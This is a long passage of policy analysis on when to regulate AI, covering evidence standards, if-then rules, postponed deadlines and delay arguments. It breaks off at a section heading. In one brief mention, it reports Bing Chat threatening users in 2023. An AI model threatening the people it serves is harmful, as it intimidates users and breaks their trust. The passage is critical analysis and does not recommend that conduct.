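In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI models. He said regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies.

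*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that this standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Much of it belongs to companies, which choose what to publish. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and some systems look safe until they fail, as the space shuttle *Challenger* did through nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

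Casper and colleagues also compare today's arguments with those of earlier campaigns against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed climate action, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They print both statements beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

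People can call for more evidence to protect an industry, as the tobacco companies did, but the same call is reasonable when the evidence is thin. Doctors already knew a great deal about smoking by 1965, whereas researchers still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The tobacco companies also worked to spread doubt, so it is more useful to ask whether those who call for evidence are helping to produce it than to compare their wording with the industry's.

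Casper and colleagues also object that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. The article should have told readers about these ties, but they don't make its argument wrong.

The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. *Process regulation* governs how developers work, like a rule requiring food companies to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of information can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information.

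"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes fifteen measures to help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, allow outside assessments, and report serious incidents. Other measures would protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its rivals. By the paper's count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

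In the waiting model, process rules such as reporting requirements raise the chance of learning the truth. Suppose this chance is only 30 per cent a year, so waiting is worth 1.6 less than acting now. A reporting rule that costs 1 and raises the chance to 90 per cent would make waiting worth 2.2 more than acting now, after subtracting the rule's cost. A government that wants to postpone an expensive rule for lack of evidence therefore has a strong reason to adopt a cheap reporting rule immediately.

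Process rules still burden companies. Outside assessments need qualified assessors, and paperwork is a bigger burden for a small company than for a large one. Casper and colleagues answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. That is a good answer for the largest developers, but it hardly applies to anyone else. Companies may also fear that what they disclose will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

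Bommasani and nineteen co-authors took a similar position in 2025. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had misused uncertainty, and urged governments not to stay idle while the evidence was weak. They wanted large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, governments to encourage testing before release and monitor harm afterwards, and the law to protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. This time the article listed many of its authors' ties to companies.

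By 2025, both groups thought governments should start collecting evidence without waiting for proof of harm. They still differ about how to treat the evidence, but none of their differences is a reason to postpone incident reports. Bommasani's group emphasises *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues warn that any forecast of marginal risk is partly speculative. They also defend rules that apply to every model above a certain cost or amount of computing power, as long as the rules require only things like registration. Bommasani's group is warier of such thresholds.

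### If-then rules

People who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. They can therefore adopt an *if-then rule*, which states in advance what evidence will make a duty apply. In the researcher Holden Karnofsky's formula, described in the AI policy publication Transformer, a model with a certain capability must have specified safeguards. For example, if a test showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, its developer might have to prove that users could not extract this help and that thieves could not steal the model.

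Karnofsky's if-then rule is a trigger that depends on whether the danger has arrived, unlike the one the EU proposed in 2025, which depended on whether standards were ready. A sceptic can accept Karnofsky's rule because, if the danger never appears, the developer only has to make a plan and keep testing.

Agreeing in advance also saves time. Transformer notes that a legislature that waits for evidence might then need another 24 months to pass a law. In the example above, a government certain to learn the truth within a year gained 4 by waiting. If it then took two more years to act on a real danger, expected harm would rise by 8, and waiting would leave it 4 worse off. If-then rules are valuable mainly because they remove this second delay.

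Triggers work only if the tests are good. An evaluation can miss a capability that users later discover, and researchers do not always know which capabilities to look for. Transformer argues that researchers know too little to write particular triggers into law, and prefers a law that requires developers to write their own and follow them. Developers would then decide when their own duties apply, and a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to set a high threshold or rush its tests.

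An if-then rule can also become a way of stalling. If nobody has to run the test by a certain date, the evidence may never arrive and the duty may never start. A fixed schedule of tests, run or checked by someone other than the developer, is a better safeguard than a fixed start date for the duty, which would defeat the rule's purpose because the danger might not exist by then. The rule also needs a trigger that comes before the harm, such as a capability test result, because a rule triggered by the first mass poisoning could not prevent it.

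### Can a weak first step do harm?

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak rule can do harm. Lawmakers who cannot agree on a strong rule may settle for a weak one because they think it is harmless. In the paper's model, a general developer builds an AI system and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it for a use such as hiring or medicine, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

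In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they always split the revenue equally. Their formulas then give these results:

| Minimum safety required by law | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
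| 0.40 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Requiring the specialist to reach 0.40 can make the product less safe, even though the companies would reach 0.50 without any law. Once that minimum is in place, the developer can make more money if it stops spending on safety and leaves the specialist to do all the safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the companies share the revenue, some minimum below the voluntary level has this effect if it applies only to the specialist.

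They also prove that slightly higher minimums for both companies can leave everyone better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both profits rise. Without a law, each company would like the other to invest more but cannot rely on it to do so.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The proofs cover one developer and one specialist, both of which obey the law exactly, and they require that everyone can measure safety perfectly and that customers reward it. If customers cannot tell a safe hiring tool from an unsafe one, companies may spend almost nothing on safety, and even a weak minimum would help. The game is also played only once, so it leaves out the main reason for starting with a weak rule, which is that lawmakers can learn from it and strengthen it later.

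Laufer and colleagues show that the effect of a weak first step depends on which companies have to take it, not that weak first steps usually do harm. A phase-in that begins with the specialists gives general developers a reason to do less about safety. The EU began with the developers of general-purpose models, and in one of the paper's numerical examples, a minimum safety requirement for the general developer alone raised safety slightly.

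### Slowing the technology instead of the rule

In the waiting model, the spread of AI is fixed and the regulator chooses when a rule should start. Economists have also studied how fast people should adopt the technology while its dangers are uncertain. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. But the new technology may prove disastrous, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back.

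If the disaster is going to happen, it arrives at a rate λ. Society starts with a belief μ that it will happen, and each quiet period lowers this belief according to

dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ).

Suppose that society starts with a belief of 20 per cent, and that a disaster, if one is coming, takes ten years on average. After ten quiet years the belief has fallen to about 8 per cent. A sector should adopt the technology when

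extra output now > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if the sector is stuck.

Sectors where a disaster would do little damage can adopt a new technology early, and the most dangerous ones should wait longest. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure the technology is safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. In their model, a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. When its benefits grow fast, most of them lie in the future, so a short delay loses little. Companies adopt too quickly because they ignore part of the harm to others. Sector-specific taxes could correct this. A government that cannot set them can still improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

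Under the kind of gradualism Acemoglu and Lensman propose, a government would put the strictest limits on a technology at the beginning, when people know least about it, and relax them as evidence of safety builds up. Phasing in a safety rule does the reverse, because it leaves the technology least restricted in that early period. A government that cites uncertainty as a reason to delay regulation should therefore explain why it doesn't also slow the use of AI in its most dangerous applications.

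Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. That may be reasonable for misuse that experts can study in a laboratory, but some faults appear only when many people use a system. For those faults, wider use produces evidence, and a ban would also stop people from learning about the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

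*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. It considers a regulator that knows no more than the company, and a company that doesn't bear all the harm it causes. The regulator can't tell what the company knows, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result. The paper proves that this rule is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns.

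Under certain conditions, the adaptive speed limit is also the only such rule that the regulator will never have a reason to abandon. New information can make a fixed starting date too early or too late, and the government must then either keep a bad date or break its promise. But a speed limit requires the regulator to measure how far a technology has spread and to enforce the cap. Lobbyists can also press for a looser limit each time the regulator adjusts it.

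Extra time helps only if people use it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines proposals to cap the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe without delaying development so long that a rival country catches up. In Gan's main scenario, safety researchers must reduce the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. At the speed Gan assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to the work. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and Gan allows 12 more, so the company has 30 months.

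If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes more than 34 months and the company cannot keep both promises. The regulator has to set the limits before anyone knows how productive the research will be. Nobody has measured the figures Gan needs, so he uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These estimates illustrate how the two promises can conflict, but they don't show how long a real delay should last.

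Gan also lists what someone would have to observe to enforce each kind of limit. Enforcing a cap on risk requires estimating the danger, while enforcing a rule that reserves a share of computing power for safety research requires only checking how the company uses its computers. The second rule is easier to verify, but it guarantees only that the company makes an effort, and the research may still not make its models safe enough.

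## What does a postponement itself change?

A real postponement affects how companies prepare, what the rule requires and which products it covers, as well as what the government knows. In the waiting model, a year's delay changes only the government's knowledge.

### How companies respond

Suppose a law will require companies to test their hiring software from next January. Getting ready on time costs a company 100. A company that does nothing pays 160 if the rule applies in January, because it has to hurry and loses sales in the meantime. If the government moves the date, that company pays only 60, because by then there is guidance and testing is cheaper. If a company puts the chance that the date will hold at *b*, doing nothing costs it on average

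160*b* + 60(1 − *b*) = 60 + 100*b*.

This is less than 100 whenever *b* is below 40 per cent.

If the government postpones the rule, a company that prepared has spent 40 more than its rival and gets nothing for it unless customers will pay extra for tested software. Judge Leventhal worried about Ford for the same reason in 1973.

Companies made this complaint about the EU's deforestation regulation, a 2023 law meant to keep cocoa, coffee, palm oil, wood and other goods off the European market if they came from recently cleared forests. It was due to apply to larger companies from the end of 2024, but the EU postponed it by a year and then proposed a second delay. Ferrero, Mars, Nestlé and others protested in an October 2025 letter that appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2025). They had invested "in good faith that the European legislative framework and timeline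 were reliable", and warned that another delay would undermine trust in Europe's commitments. They also stood to gain if the EU held less prepared rivals to the deadline, but they had still spent money relying on it.

A postponement also affects companies that have not yet prepared. Suppose they think it equally likely that the government never moves a deadline or that it moves 70 per cent of them. They put the chance that the date will hold at ½ × 100 + ½ × 30 = 65 per cent, which is high enough for them to prepare. One postponement rules out the first possibility, so the chance that the next date will hold falls to 30 per cent. They stop preparing, even though the rule and its costs have not changed.

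REAL ID, a 2005 US law, set security standards for the driving licences people show at airports. In January 2024, after several extensions, only about 56 per cent of licences and identity cards met the standards. TSA's *Minimum Standards for Drivers Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2025) says people might expect more extensions and "not feel urgency" to get a new card. It warned that a last-minute rush could then overwhelm licensing offices, which would have been a reason to postpone again. These were officials' judgments, not measurements. Many states had also objected to the law's cost and its effect on privacy, according to Fox News' *Real ID deadline nears, lawmakers warn of privacy concerns*.

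### Why companies may doubt an announced date

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why people may doubt a government's plans even when the government means them. Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and says it will not protect any that people build there. Once the houses are there, its best choice is to build dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build the houses and get the levees. If they expected no levees, they would build elsewhere and nobody would need protection.

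In the two-period version of their model, people first make a decision *x*₁, which depends partly on the policy *π*₂ they expect later. The best plan for *π*₂ satisfies

(effect of *π*₂ on welfare with *x*₁ fixed) + (effect of *π*₂ on *x*₁) × (effect of *x*₁ on welfare) = 0.

By the second period, *x*₁ can no longer change. A government that chooses the best policy at that point leaves out the second term, so it departs from the plan that was best at the start. Economists call this *time inconsistency*.

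For a deadline, *x*₁ is how much companies prepare and *π*₂ is whether the government enforces the rule on time. If few companies are ready in January, enforcement could take most hiring software off the market, so postponing may be the better choice. But companies that foresee this have less reason to prepare, which makes postponement more likely. Each extension can be reasonable when the government grants it, even though everyone would have been better off if companies had believed the government would enforce the first deadline.

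Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen to policymakers who are neither stupid nor evil. They recommend simple rules, so that the public notices when a government departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that Congress's tax and monetary rules take effect only after two years. If the same delay applied to changes in deadlines, a legislature could not postpone a rule a few weeks before it was due.

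A deadline that is hard to move is useful only if companies can meet it. If nobody has written the technical standards, companies may believe the deadline will hold and still miss it. The government would then have to either enforce a rule that companies could not follow or use its emergency exception, and it would have to define an emergency narrowly enough to exclude its own delays.

### What opponents can do with the time

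The law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules also changed other parts of the Act. Both times the EU delayed its deforestation regulation, the European Parliament also sought to change other parts of that regulation.

In November 2024 the European Parliament voted 371 to 240 for the first delay and for a new category of countries with "no risk" of deforestation (IEU Monitoring, 2024). The EU's member states did not accept the category, and according to Just Food, the final agreement changed only the dates.

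The second delay, a year later, did change the rule. The official reason, given in the European Parliament's *Deforestation law*, was to allow time to improve the IT system companies would use to file their declarations. But the same agreement removed printed products from the law, reduced the duties of small growers and ordered a review of the law's burdens by April 2026. The European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments* explains that companies further down the supply chain no longer had to file their own declarations.

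Some of these changes may have improved the law. A small forest owner in a low-risk country now files one simple declaration, and a chocolate maker does not repeat checks an importer has already made. But a fault in a computer system did not justify exempting books. In its May 2026 review, the Commission proposed no further amendments. LexBlog explains that reopening the text could have put the whole regulation at risk.

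### What happens to products sold in the meantime

Lawmakers include grandfather clauses, which exempt products already on the market, because changing a product that people already use can be expensive or impossible, and because its maker followed the rules in force when it was sold. The cut-off date for the exemption is usually the day the rule starts to apply. If the government postpones the rule, the cut-off usually moves too, and products sold between the old date and the new one become exempt when they would have had to comply.

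Suppose companies launch 60 hiring tools a year and customers use each for six years, so 360 are in use at any time. If the rule covers every tool in use, a one-year delay leaves 360 tools untested for one more year. If the rule has a grandfather clause that exempts tools launched before it takes effect, the delay exempts the 60 tools launched that year for six years each. Either way, the delay adds 360 years of untested use. The effect ends after a year without the clause, but with it, some of the additional exempt tools stay in use until seven years after the rule's original start date.

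Companies may also hurry to launch products before the cut-off. If they launch 90 tools that year instead of 60, the delay adds 540 years of untested use. An exemption also gives owners a reason to keep their existing products. Many American coal power plants escaped the Clean Air Act's limits for new plants because they already existed, and their owners ran them for decades.

Most grandfather clauses, including the one in the AI Act, stop protecting a product when its maker changes it significantly. A power plant may go for years without a major change, but software companies update their products constantly. The exemption will soon end if small updates count as significant, but it can last indefinitely if a company can replace the AI model inside a hiring tool without losing it. A company might also put off a useful improvement to keep the exemption.

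The EU's regulation on medical devices shows why lawmakers may still choose a generous exemption. It has applied since May 2021, but devices approved under the older rules could stay on sale during a transition period. By early 2023 there were too few bodies to certify them all, and hospitals might have run short of devices. The EU therefore extended the period and, as Intertek's *The MDR/IVDR amendment is published in the EU's Official Journal* notes, removed the deadline for sellers to clear their old stock. Patients could still get pacemakers and syringes, although these had not yet passed the stricter checks.

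### What a delay can improve

Industry hopes a postponement will bring lower costs and finished guidance. The extra time also lets authorities train inspectors, and it may reduce legal challenges, because a company has less to argue about in court when it knew what the rule required.

In its review of the deforestation law, the Commission estimated that administrative costs would fall by 75 per cent. LexBlog attributes this to simpler duties, clearer guidance, a shorter list of products and a better IT system. The delay gave the EU time to make these changes, but would have saved companies little without them. The Commission also found that the law was already changing supply chains, so some early preparation was useful before it applied.

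A grace period can bring some of these benefits without moving the date. In a letter on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, another group of companies and organisations asked for a grace period of at least six months. They argued that companies, farmers and authorities would learn how to make the deforestation law work only by starting to use it. Similarly, US officials kept the REAL ID date of 7 May 2025 but let federal agencies start with warnings, as long as full enforcement began by 5 May 2027. The officials thought travellers would be more likely to get a new card after a personal warning than after a general announcement.

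### Delays in other fields

| Rule | First date | Later dates, with the main reasons | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU deforestation regulation, larger companies | December 2024 | December 2025, because companies and trading partners said they were not ready; December 2026, because of the IT system | Still due to apply on 30 December 2026 |
| EU medical devices regulation, end of the transition for older devices | May 2024 | End of 2027 for higher-risk devices and end of 2028 for others, because of a shortage of certifiers | Transition still under way |
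| US REAL ID | May 2008 | May 2011, because states objected, and later October 2020; then October 2021, May 2023 and May 2025, because of the pandemic and its backlogs | Phased enforcement since May 2025, to be complete by May 2027 |
| US positive train control | December 2015 | December 2018, or December 2020 for railways that met conditions, because the technology was not ready | Completed in December 2020 |
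| Montreal Protocol, end of CFCs in developing countries | 2010 | None, because the treaty allowed the extra time from the start | Largely completed on time |

The deforestation law may soon apply. In October, Bambridge-Sutton (2026) judged in *The EUDR is on the horizon* that a third delay was possible but less likely than the law taking effect, despite strong American opposition. At the end of that month, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave 30 December as the date. REAL ID still faced resistance days before enforcement began. Kaste (2025) reported that Maine had asked for another delay because only about a quarter of its licences complied.

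Railways did finish installing positive train control, a system that automatically stops or slows a train if the driver misses a red signal or goes too fast. Congress required it in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. According to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), 20 of the 29 railways that government auditors interviewed expected to finish one to five years late. They had real difficulties. The system had more than 20 major components, many of them new, and few companies supplied them. Each railway's system also had to work with other railways' trains running on its tracks, and one freight company had 260 other operators on its tracks.

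In October 2015, two months before the deadline for positive train control, Congress extended it to the end of 2018. *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* (Reyes, 2018) lists six conditions a railway had to meet by then to get up to two more years. They included installing all the equipment, acquiring the radio frequencies, training staff and starting to use the system on part of the network. Each railway also had to set yearly milestones, and the Federal Railroad Administration could fine it for missing them. In 2017 the agency took action against seven railways for failing to install equipment on schedule and seven for late progress reports.

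By the end of 2018 only four of the 41 railways had fully finished, according to ENR's *Railroads Meet Train-Systems Deadline*, but the others had done enough to avoid penalties. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles of route.

The milestones probably helped, because they let the agency act years before the final date. But it also helped that the government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans, and that the agency had only 41 railways to watch. It could also count the equipment they had installed, while progress on REAL ID depended on tens of millions of people renewing their licences. The extension was less strict than it looked, because within weeks Congress took away the agency's power to reject the railways' plans and barred it from insisting on 2018.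 During the delay, in December 2017, an Amtrak train derailed in Washington State on a line where the system was not yet working, killing three people.

The medical devices extension also came with conditions. To keep the extra time, most manufacturers had to apply for certification by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a certifier by that September. A company that ignored the new rules therefore lost its exemption years before the final date.

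The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, gave developing countries a later schedule from the start, so this was a phase-in rather than a postponement. Those that used little of the controlled chemicals could wait ten years longer than rich countries to cut back. From 1991, rich countries paid into a fund that covered the extra cost of switching. China and India joined the treaty only after governments had agreed to create the fund. Rich countries ended nearly all production of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases, by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Scientists later detected new emissions of one CFC and traced a large share to eastern China, but the emissions fell after the authorities acted. Developing countries now have until 2030 to phase out most of the gases that first replaced CFCs.

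These five cases illustrate what can happen after a delay. They are not a random sample of delayed rules, so they can't show how often a delay ends in compliance. The two successes also can't prove that money and milestones caused compliance.

### What a year means in AI

Positive train control took twelve years to arrive, but in 2020 it still prevented the kind of collision Congress had in mind in 2008. AI changes much faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The two results are 13 months apart, which is less than the 16 months by which the EU postponed its high-risk rules for the listed uses.

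Lawmakers can no longer assume that the products on sale when a rule starts will resemble those they had in mind when they wrote it. However, a company may still sell the same hiring tool in 2027 that it sold in 2025, and the index measures how well agents do freelance work, not how dangerous such a tool is.

Such a change will weaken some requirements more than others. A duty not to reject women unfairly makes sense whatever software a company uses, but a duty to let a recruiter check each score depends on the software producing a score and a person then deciding. If an AI agent finds candidates, writes to them and interviews them, it may have excluded most people before the recruiter sees anything. The rule would apply on its new date but not cover the most important decisions.

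In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, the law professor Thibault Schrepel argues that delaying a rigid law does not solve this problem. He wants the law to require data collection on its effects and to set thresholds, such as a number of incidents or a level of costs for small companies, above which lawmakers would have to revise it.

Frequent revision could make companies doubt the rules again, and each revision would give opponents another chance to weaken them. In Kydland and Prescott's theory, a government can commit to a plan that depends on what it later observes, which partly addresses both problems. If a law states in advance which evidence will lead to a revision and which parts may change, companies can prepare for the rest. For example, an authority could update the method for testing hiring software every year without changing the duty to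 test it or the date.

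## Which signs separate a principled delay from stalling?

People who want to delay a rule nearly always give a reason. For two centuries, writers have listed many of these reasons to help people recognise bad excuses.

### Lists of delay arguments

In 1809, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham began collecting the arguments that politicians used to block reform, and by 1811 he had nearly 50 types, according to Singer (2015). *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), which a friend edited from Bentham's unfinished papers, describes a group of "fallacies of delay", two of which often come up in disputes about timing.

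Bentham called "Wait a little, this is not the time" the procrastinator's argument, and thought people used it when they opposed a measure but were afraid or ashamed to admit it. He considered it a fallacy only when speakers called a measure premature without offering proof, such as evidence that information is missing or that some preparation has to come first. A minister who shows that no laboratory can yet test hiring software does not commit the fallacy.

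In the snail's-pace argument, the case for going slowly rests on "gradual" sounding moderate. Bentham imagines a man who keeps six racehorses but cannot afford even one. The man spends a year deciding which to give up, parts with one the year after, and then drops the matter, believing he has shown that he is economical. Bentham concedes that an honest reformer might attack abuses one at a time to avoid uniting their defenders, or wait until the public understands what is wrong. These concessions are hard to reconcile with his claim that anyone who opposes removing a nuisance today will oppose removing it on every other day.

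In *Microcosmographia Academica* (1908), the Cambridge classicist Francis Cornford mocked the excuses academics give for delay. His "Principle of Unripe Time" is that people should not yet do what they already think right, because the right moment has not arrived. He compared time to the medlar, a fruit with "a trick of going rotten before it is ripe". He also noticed that people who ask for a "fair trial" always want it for the present system rather than the proposed one.

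*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) gives a more systematic list, from climate policy. It describes twelve arguments that people who accept climate change use to justify doing little about it, and sorts them into four groups by what the speaker denies. Each group has a close counterpart in debates about AI.

| What the speaker denies | Example from climate policy | Similar argument about AI |
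|---|---|---|
| That we should act first | Our country produces only a small share of emissions | Other countries will build the technology anyway |
| That large changes are necessary | New technology will cut emissions without new rules | Voluntary commitments are enough |
| That action is worth its cost | Climate policy will destroy jobs | Safety rules will ruin start-ups |
| That action is still possible | It is too late to prevent a catastrophe | Nobody can control AI any more |

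The last of these AI arguments was common in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and finds that industry witnesses often described AI development as unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He was right that anyone can read published algorithms and send software around the world in seconds. But a government that cannot stop people from copying software can still require an employer to test it before using it.

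Lamb and colleagues built their list of arguments from their own expertise, testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news reports from several countries. They did not measure how often people use each argument or how much it slows climate policy.

### Why a familiar argument may still be right

In June 1789 James Madison asked the US House of Representatives to consider the constitutional amendments that became the Bill of Rights. James Jackson of Georgia moved to put the subject off until March 1790, so that the new Constitution could have "a fair trial". Rudanko (2009), in *Reinstating and Defining Ad Socordiam as an Informal Fallacy*, argues that Jackson really wanted to kill the amendments. Jackson was a Federalist, and most Federalists disliked the idea of amendments. Two members, including Madison, said during the debate that Jackson opposed amending the Constitution, and Jackson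 did not deny it when he spoke again. Rudanko admits that a long-lost letter could still prove this reading wrong.

Rudanko is probably right about what Jackson wanted. But if other members already knew what he wanted, Jackson can't have deceived many people. His reason for delay was not absurd, because the new government had been at work for only three months. He had also never accepted a duty to amend the Constitution, so he was opposing a change rather than stalling one.

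Industry's complaints about regulation are also predictable, but they are sometimes true. After Congress tightened the testing of medicines in 1962, critics complained for years of a "drug lag" that kept new treatments from patients (*The Digital Gorilla*, 2026). They had a point, since the US drug regulator typically took 26.6 months to review a new medicine before 1992, according to figures in Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). That year Congress let the regulator charge companies fees to pay for reviews, and after this and later reforms the typical time fell to about 10 months. The government dealt with the complaint mainly by making reviews faster, and it kept the requirement to show that a medicine is safe and works.

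Critics of the climate list object that it leaves out who is speaking. An oil exporter that praises future clean technology while drilling new wells may be making an excuse, but a country that is cutting its emissions fast can praise the same technology as part of its plan. A warning that a carbon tax will hurt the poor may come from a lobbyist who opposes all carbon taxes, or from a charity that wants poor households to get the money back. If both warnings count as "delay", supporters of the tax can use the label to avoid answering the charity.

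Lamb and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that the arguments often contain some truth and that people may use them in good faith. They write that a politician who favours a modest climate policy because the public won't support a stronger one may be right, but is delaying if he or she does nothing to build that support. The politician would say the same thing in either case, so listeners have to look at what he or she does next.

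Reformers can cause delay too. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, warns that people who insist on transforming the whole economy may crowd out smaller steps that are possible now. He also defends official targets, which Lamb and colleagues distrust, because investors and campaigners can use even a weak target to press for more. An activist who rejects a rule on reporting AI incidents because only a full licensing system would be enough may end up with neither. Stern says evidence is needed to settle whether small steps compete with large ones. Cornford would add that some people demand a more sweeping reform because they hope to prevent any reform at all.

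### The argument that rivals will gain

Arguments about foreign rivals need a closer look because they could justify postponing almost any AI rule. Abiri sums up the usual version as "win first, tidy up later", meaning that a country should put off safety rules until it has a lead that its rivals cannot close. This makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules would slow companies enough to matter, and arriving first improves the country's safety more than the lack of rules reduces it.

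So far, leads in AI have been short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Abiri concludes that advantages in AI last for months, not decades. However, the figures end in early 2025 and would not show a lead in models that the public could not yet try.

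A short lead is a particular problem for anyone who has accepted a rule but wants to postpone it until the lead is secure. If no lead is ever secure, the postponement is permanent.

The evidence on how much rules slow companies is mixed. Abiri cites a British scheme in which financial firms tried out new products under a regulator's supervision and got approval 40 per cent faster. But firms in such a scheme get extra help, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary rules. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, which undermines the claim that Chinese developers work without any, but a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. Abiri also admits that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing an American banking law that raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

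It also matters whether a rule delays the release of finished models or slows their development. Suppose a country is three months ahead. Holding each finished model for two weeks of testing shrinks the lead once, to about two and a half months. A rule that makes development 10 per cent slower takes 1.2 months off the lead every year and eliminates it in two and a half years.

Abiri expects a race without rules to make every country less safe, because rivals would soon acquire the same dangerous capabilities while the public remained unprotected against AI-run cyberattacks and biological weapons designed with AI. The best reply is that a short lead may be enough, and Abiri concedes that giving up the rules might be rational if one year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence.

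Nobody can rule that out, but the reply applies only to rules that slow the development of the most advanced models. Requiring employers to test hiring software has almost no effect on such a race. Even for advanced models, a government that relies on the reply should be able to say how long the rule would delay development, how it will use the lead, and when the rule will take effect.

### How a promise can shrink

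An accepted duty can disappear without anyone openly rejecting it. In Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* (1811), John Dashwood promises his dying father that he will do everything he can to make his stepmother and three half-sisters comfortable. He privately decides to give the sisters £3,000, which he can easily afford, and then discusses it with his wife, Fanny.

| What John plans to give | Why the couple think it is too much |
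|---|---|
| £3,000, shared by the three sisters | It would rob their own little boy |
| £1,500 | The sisters will have enough when their mother dies |
| £100 a year to the mother for life | She is healthy and might live a long time |
| £50 now and then | His father never meant him to give money at all |
| Help with moving house, and gifts of fish and game | |

By the end of the conversation, John believes he will be keeping his promise in full. Poovey (2019), in *Ideological Contradictions*, points out that the couple's exaggerated language gives them away. They tell themselves the original gift would impoverish their son "to the most dreadful degree", although he is already heir to a large estate.

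The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *Jane Austen vs Climate Economics*, uses an example from Austen to illustrate morally corrupt reasoning and finds strong resemblances in the debate over climate policy. He argues that such reasoning is hard to resist because it appeals to values that deserve respect. Fanny cites a parent's duty to a child, caution about open-ended payments and the dead man's real wishes. A sensible person might accept any one of these.

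John makes two mistakes that a legislature could also make. He should compare each plan with what he first thought his promise required, but he compares it with the previous plan, so no single cut looks large. He also listens only to someone who would lose money if he kept his promise. His sisters cannot object, because their father never named a sum and nobody told them about the £3,000. A published law is harder to weaken gradually, because anyone can compare the new text with the old.

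Weakening a rule in several steps does not prove that any one step is wrong. A government that postpones a rule, then exempts small companies and then cuts the paperwork may have a good reason each time, but it should still have to justify the combined effect of these changes.

### Seven tests of conduct

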